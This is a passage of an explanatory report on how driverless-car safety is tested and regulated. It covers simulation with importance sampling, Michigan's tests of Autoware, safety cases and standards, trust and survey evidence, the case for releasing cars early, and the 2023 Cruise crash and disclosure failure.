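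Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those cases, so the true rate is one crash per million trips. The simulator makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips. In 1,000 simulated trips there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated rate is

50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 1 in a million

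Seeing 50 crashes without this method would take about 50 million trips. But the estimate depends on p, the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If they are really three times as common, the estimated crash rate is too low by a factor of three, and running more simulations won't correct it. Events that the designers left out never occur in the simulation.

### The Michigan tests

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers use these methods on driverless cars without needing to know how the software works. Most of the researchers are at the University of Michigan, and the US Department of Transportation paid for part of the work, according to an earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

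The first of their two tests resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, each in dozens of situations of varying difficulty. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and graded each test situation by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. They run each situation three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides even once.

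In *Part II* of the study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test in simulation to Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. Autoware passed on six skills, including following another car, obeying traffic lights and giving way to people at a crosswalk, and failed on eight others.

| Skill | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
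| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that strays into its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

The test contains an unusually large share of difficult situations, so these rates don't predict rates on the road. A pass is also limited evidence of safety. Autoware had no collisions in 108 runs with cut-ins, but a car that crashed in 2.7% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

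The second test estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other vehicles drove like people, except that the simulator made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and used importance sampling to correct the estimated crash rate for this. Autoware's estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles. The average human rate, from Michigan's crash data, was one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

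The comparison is inexact because the simulation counts contacts at less than 5 mph, while crash records usually leave out many minor bumps. If half of all human crashes go unrecorded, the ratio falls to about 500. An error in the other direction is probably larger. The simulation gave Autoware the true position of every object, so the test left out any mistakes Autoware would have made in recognising them.

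The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. At one small roundabout, another car edging in at a particular angle made Autoware replan its route and then stop permanently. The researchers reported this, and the developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street because its predictions did not account for the other driver's red light.

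### What such tests can predict

A simulation is more reliable for showing that a car is much less safe than human drivers than for showing that it is about as safe. Autoware would still be much worse than a human driver even if the simulation were wrong by a factor of ten. For a car roughly as safe as people, an error of a factor of two could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than they are. Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crash at nearly the real rate (2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00). This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces traffic among people, but it doesn't show how people behave around an automated car.

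The results also apply only to the simulated operating domain of urban streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in dry weather. None of the 14 skills involves a school bus, a flood or a closed freeway lane, all of which have led to Waymo recalls. The method allows testers to add such situations, but only if someone anticipates them.

Liu and colleagues defend the emphasis on ordinary skills by citing a study in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test those skills. But most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so most crashes would too, even if each mile driven in unusual conditions were far more dangerous.

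Testing real cars avoids some of the doubts about simulation, but it is slow. At Mcity, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, stopped correctly in all ten trials with a robotic dummy car or child. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Liu and colleagues present the trials only to show that outsiders can test a commercial car.

### Safety cases and standards

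No single method covers everything, so developers combine the results in a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for Britain's defence laboratory, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, a developer might claim that a car detects pedestrians reliably and offer test results as evidence. If all the test pictures were taken by day, that is a defeater. The developer can answer it by testing at night or by restricting the car to daylight.

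*Certified Control* compares verification by design to trusting a new skyscraper. Engineers can't test whether the building will collapse, so they rely on structural calculations. The comparison makes software seem more trustworthy than it is, since engineers understand steel much better than they understand neural networks.

The quality of a safety case also depends on how well people challenge it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record.

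Several standards guide this work for cars. Salako and Muhammad describe the main ones:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by the sun.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts those two standards to components that use AI.
- UL 4600 sets out how to build and scrutinise the safety case for an autonomous product.

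None of them sets a maximum crash rate for the car.

### What regulators require

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have audited procedures for managing safety, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and monitor their cars in use. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

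In practice, the UN rules mainly require a sound process and set no crash rate to meet, although that last requirement sounds like a demand for proof that the car matches people. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the rules centre on a safety case and that the performance requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers choose how to apply the idea of a "competent and careful" driver, a phrase close to the wording of Britain's law, and explain their choice. They can compare the car with data on real drivers or with a description of good driving, and no method has priority.

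The legal force of the global rules for self-driving cars varies by country. Countries adopted the same text under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, approval in one member country allows sales in the others, and the secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own law.

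American manufacturers certify their own cars, and there is still no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but companies don't have to prove to the agency beforehand that their cars drive better than people. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and objective ways to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

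Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* reports that NHTSA was still preparing the first request for comments in September 2026. NHTSA's approach resembles Michigan's driving exam more than the UN's safety case. A manufacturer would know for certain whether its car had passed, but could design the car around the test.

In aviation, EASA is adapting the DO-178C approach to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance replaces the link from requirements to code with "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the network on data not used in training. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA published a first formal proposal for comment in November 2025.

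EASA's approach also focuses on process. It keeps the existing limits on how often an aircraft's systems may fail and doesn't require developers to show that the network outperforms a pilot. EASA did, however, make a comparison with people when it studied whether one pilot could replace two.

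## Trust and how safe is safe enough

Even a system that passes every test prevents accidents only if people use it, and how much they rely on it depends partly on trust. The research review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

### Calibrated trust

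Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If people trust a system too much, they rely on it where it doesn't work, as drivers do when they stop supervising a partially automated car. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't notice that its automatic navigation had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours and ran aground. If people trust a system too little, they refuse to use it even where it would outperform them. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

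Suppose an automated system handles 990 of every 1,000 cases correctly and always fails on the other 10, while a person has a 95% chance of getting any given case right.

| Who handles the cases | Expected failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The person handles all of them | 50 |
| The system handles all of them | 10 |
| The person takes over in 10 random cases | 10.4 |
| The person takes over in the 10 that defeat the system | 0.5 |

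Refusing to use the system adds 40 failures, while relying on it everywhere leaves about nine that the person could have prevented. To prevent those nine, the person has to know which cases the system can't handle. Knowing only that it is 99% reliable doesn't help, because taking over in a random 1% of cases makes the result slightly worse. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, so knowing the system's limits matters most to the company and the regulator, who decide where the cars may drive.

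### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon a good forecaster after seeing it make mistakes. In three of their five studies, volunteers used application data to predict how well business students would do. In the other two, they predicted how US states would rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to see how accurate the model was, how accurate a person was, both or neither. The volunteers then chose whether the model's or the person's predictions would determine their cash bonus.

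The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Yet volunteers who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

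The volunteers judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Volunteers who saw their own results lost less than half as much confidence in themselves, and that drop could be due to chance. But the model's errors were conspicuous, missing a student's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average. A robotaxi passenger sees far fewer mistakes, so the effect may be weaker for driverless cars.

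Later experiments found ways to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Similarly, most Americans in a survey by the automotive services company Cox Automotive wanted the option of taking the wheel of a self-driving car (Marketplace, *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 2026). Giving them that option could make the car more acceptable but less safe, since people often take over badly.

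In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people making estimates and forecasts changed their answers more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Their volunteers hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. The result is compatible with the aversion Dietvorst found, because Dietvorst's volunteers also had more confidence in the model than in people until they saw its results. People may trust a machine at first and lose that trust after they see it make errors.

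### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, asking some about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. Each person rated how acceptable various risks were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The study then compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added 549 people in South Korea. This table shows how many times as safe as human-driven cars the participants required self-driving cars to be.

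| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

In a survey of South Koreans, half accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human driving but only about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. The country's actual risk from road traffic was about 8.5 in 100,000. The other half therefore rejected a risk from human driving well below the one they already live with, so such surveys are a poor guide to what people will tolerate in practice.

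In another experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and the researchers attributed this to lower trust rather than to greater fear.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on how safe self-driving cars must be before people will ride in them. In the first, only 11% were willing to ride in a car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. One explanation is that people think they drive better than average and so expect to gain little from such a car. The typical participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

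Most drivers can be safer than average, because a small number of drunk or reckless drivers cause much of the harm. The second study avoided this problem by asking people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, when accurate answers would have given a median of about 50%.

People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more safety from self-driving cars, but the third study casts doubt on whether the high self-ratings cause the higher demands. The researchers told some participants that most people overrate their own driving, which lowered these participants' average estimate of their own rank from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. Correcting people's opinion of their own driving may therefore do little to make them accept the cars.

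Comparisons with drivers also leave out people who aren't driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on that measure, which exceeds the requirement for injuries in both Asian surveys. Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars meet the requirement for deaths.

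### Surveys in 2026

Most Americans remain wary despite that record. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that Britons were the most wary of those surveyed, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

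Many people who live where robotaxis operate still doubt that they are safe. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May were sceptical of robotaxis' safety, and only 5% had recently used one. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston consider the cars safe. The group behind that poll campaigns for stricter rules.

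The Cox survey, published in October, is more favourable. It found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis and 18% had already used one, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. The 18% is hard to believe, and Pew's 5% is more plausible. Cox's figure would mean nearly 50 million adults, but Waymo, the largest American operator, provides about 26 million rides a year at its current pace, many to repeat customers.

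People who have ridden in driverless cars like them much more than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. Part of that gap must exist because nervous people choose not to ride. When Cox asked riders whether their opinion had changed, 83% said it had improved. That is better evidence that riding changes minds, though it depends on riders remembering their earlier opinion correctly.

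A pleasant ride is weak evidence of safety, however. If a robotaxi had 100 times Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a passenger on a five-mile trip would still have a 99.97% chance of avoiding one. Riding can therefore lead people who trusted robotaxis too little to trust them too much.

### Whether to release cars early

If the public waits for driverless cars to be several times as safe as human drivers, human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures, and waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) also describes this comparison.

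| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first driverless cars would save few lives. If they covered 10% of miles and had 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 370 of roughly 37,000 deaths a year. Most of the benefit would come later, because by 2040 people would have been buying driverless cars for 20 years instead of just starting to.

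The argument holds only if cars improve through use and would improve much more slowly without wide release. Waymo's record is evidence against the second condition. After years of testing with safety drivers, the company reported 80% fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, when its fleet was small. The reported advantage has hardly grown since. But a small fleet prevents few deaths however safe it is, so slow expansion still allows deaths that a larger fleet could prevent.

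The argument also depends on early crashes not turning the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded another company in the field, and says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

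A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a car was 10% safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming a death rate 10% below that of human drivers takes about 51 billion miles of driving, nearly 190 times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Under a policy of releasing slightly safer cars, a regulator could therefore approve some that are more dangerous than human drivers.

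### Who bears the risk

Fewer deaths overall can still mean more deaths in some groups. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They expect the public to reject such a trade-off, especially if the victims are children, road workers or disabled people. Waymo's results show no such increase in harm to pedestrians or cyclists. Injury crashes were 93% rarer than the human benchmark for pedestrians and 86% rarer for cyclists. Road workers may be an exception, because Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes.

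Consent is a related problem because pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't choose whether to encounter a robotaxi. If a company releases cars that drive worse than people and hopes to improve them through experience, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected this approach in 2017, saying that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The objection is weaker against cars that are already safer than human drivers for everyone they encounter.

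Society lets teenagers learn on public roads, although they have far more fatal crashes per mile than older drivers. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that this is a weak precedent for automated vehicles because teenagers are a small share of drivers and mature within a few years. An automated fleet that drove like an 18-year-old might make up much of a city's traffic and not improve. Regulators order recalls for specific defects, so they might have no grounds to act against a car that crashed more often than others but had no identifiable defect.

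If companies lost the incentive to improve driverless cars after release, most of the benefit that Kalra and Groves predict would disappear. If the cars drove 80% of miles with a death rate 10% below that of human drivers, they would prevent about 3,000 of 37,000 deaths a year. If their death rate were 90% lower, they would prevent about 27,000. Competition and lawsuits would still push companies to improve, but a regulator could make improvement more certain by raising the required standard over time.

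### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise's collapse shows that trust also depends on whether a company is honest about its failures. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

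Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

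On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

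CleanTechnica's *How Many Robotaxis Are Crashing?* (2025) says Cruise seemed level with Waymo for a while, and attributes the end of Cruise's robotaxi service to the accident. General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons, so the accident may not have been the only cause. It did make Cruise lose more than a year of driverless service while Waymo expanded.

One more crash barely changed Cruise's crash rate. But Lee and See argue that people base trust on how a system works and what its makers intend, not just on how it performs. When a company hides what happened in one crash, regulators have reason to doubt its reports of the others. They can't easily check those reports, because crash rates depend on data that companies supply. In the Texas poll, between 80% and 83% of people wanted companies to report every collision to the government.

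### What crash rates leave out

Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that people care about how a crash happens and who gets hurt. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. They may blame a robotaxi more for one crash that any attentive driver would have avoided than they credit it for preventing a hundred ordinary ones.

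Cities also care whether stopped robotaxis block fire engines, even if nobody is hurt. Riders care about how the trip feels, and 27% of people in the Cox survey thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant. Programming the cars to drive more assertively could please passengers but make the cars somewhat less safe.

A lower crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes overall. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides increased total driving by 30%, deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The extra trips would still have value, particularly for people who can't drive.

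Some objections would remain even if driverless cars never crashed. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a study of 4,631 Americans in which about 85% expected driverless cars to destroy jobs and 46% expected them to widen income gaps. Participants answered in 2021, before most Americans could hail a robotaxi.

Koopman would replace the single crash rate with several minimum standards. A car would have to be at least as safe as comparable human-driven cars overall, obey traffic law, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and have no unresolved safety defects. Good results on one standard could not make up for failing another. A car that would save many lives might therefore have to wait while engineers fixed a less deadly problem. A regulator can reduce that harm by restricting the car only where it falls short, as California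 did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.
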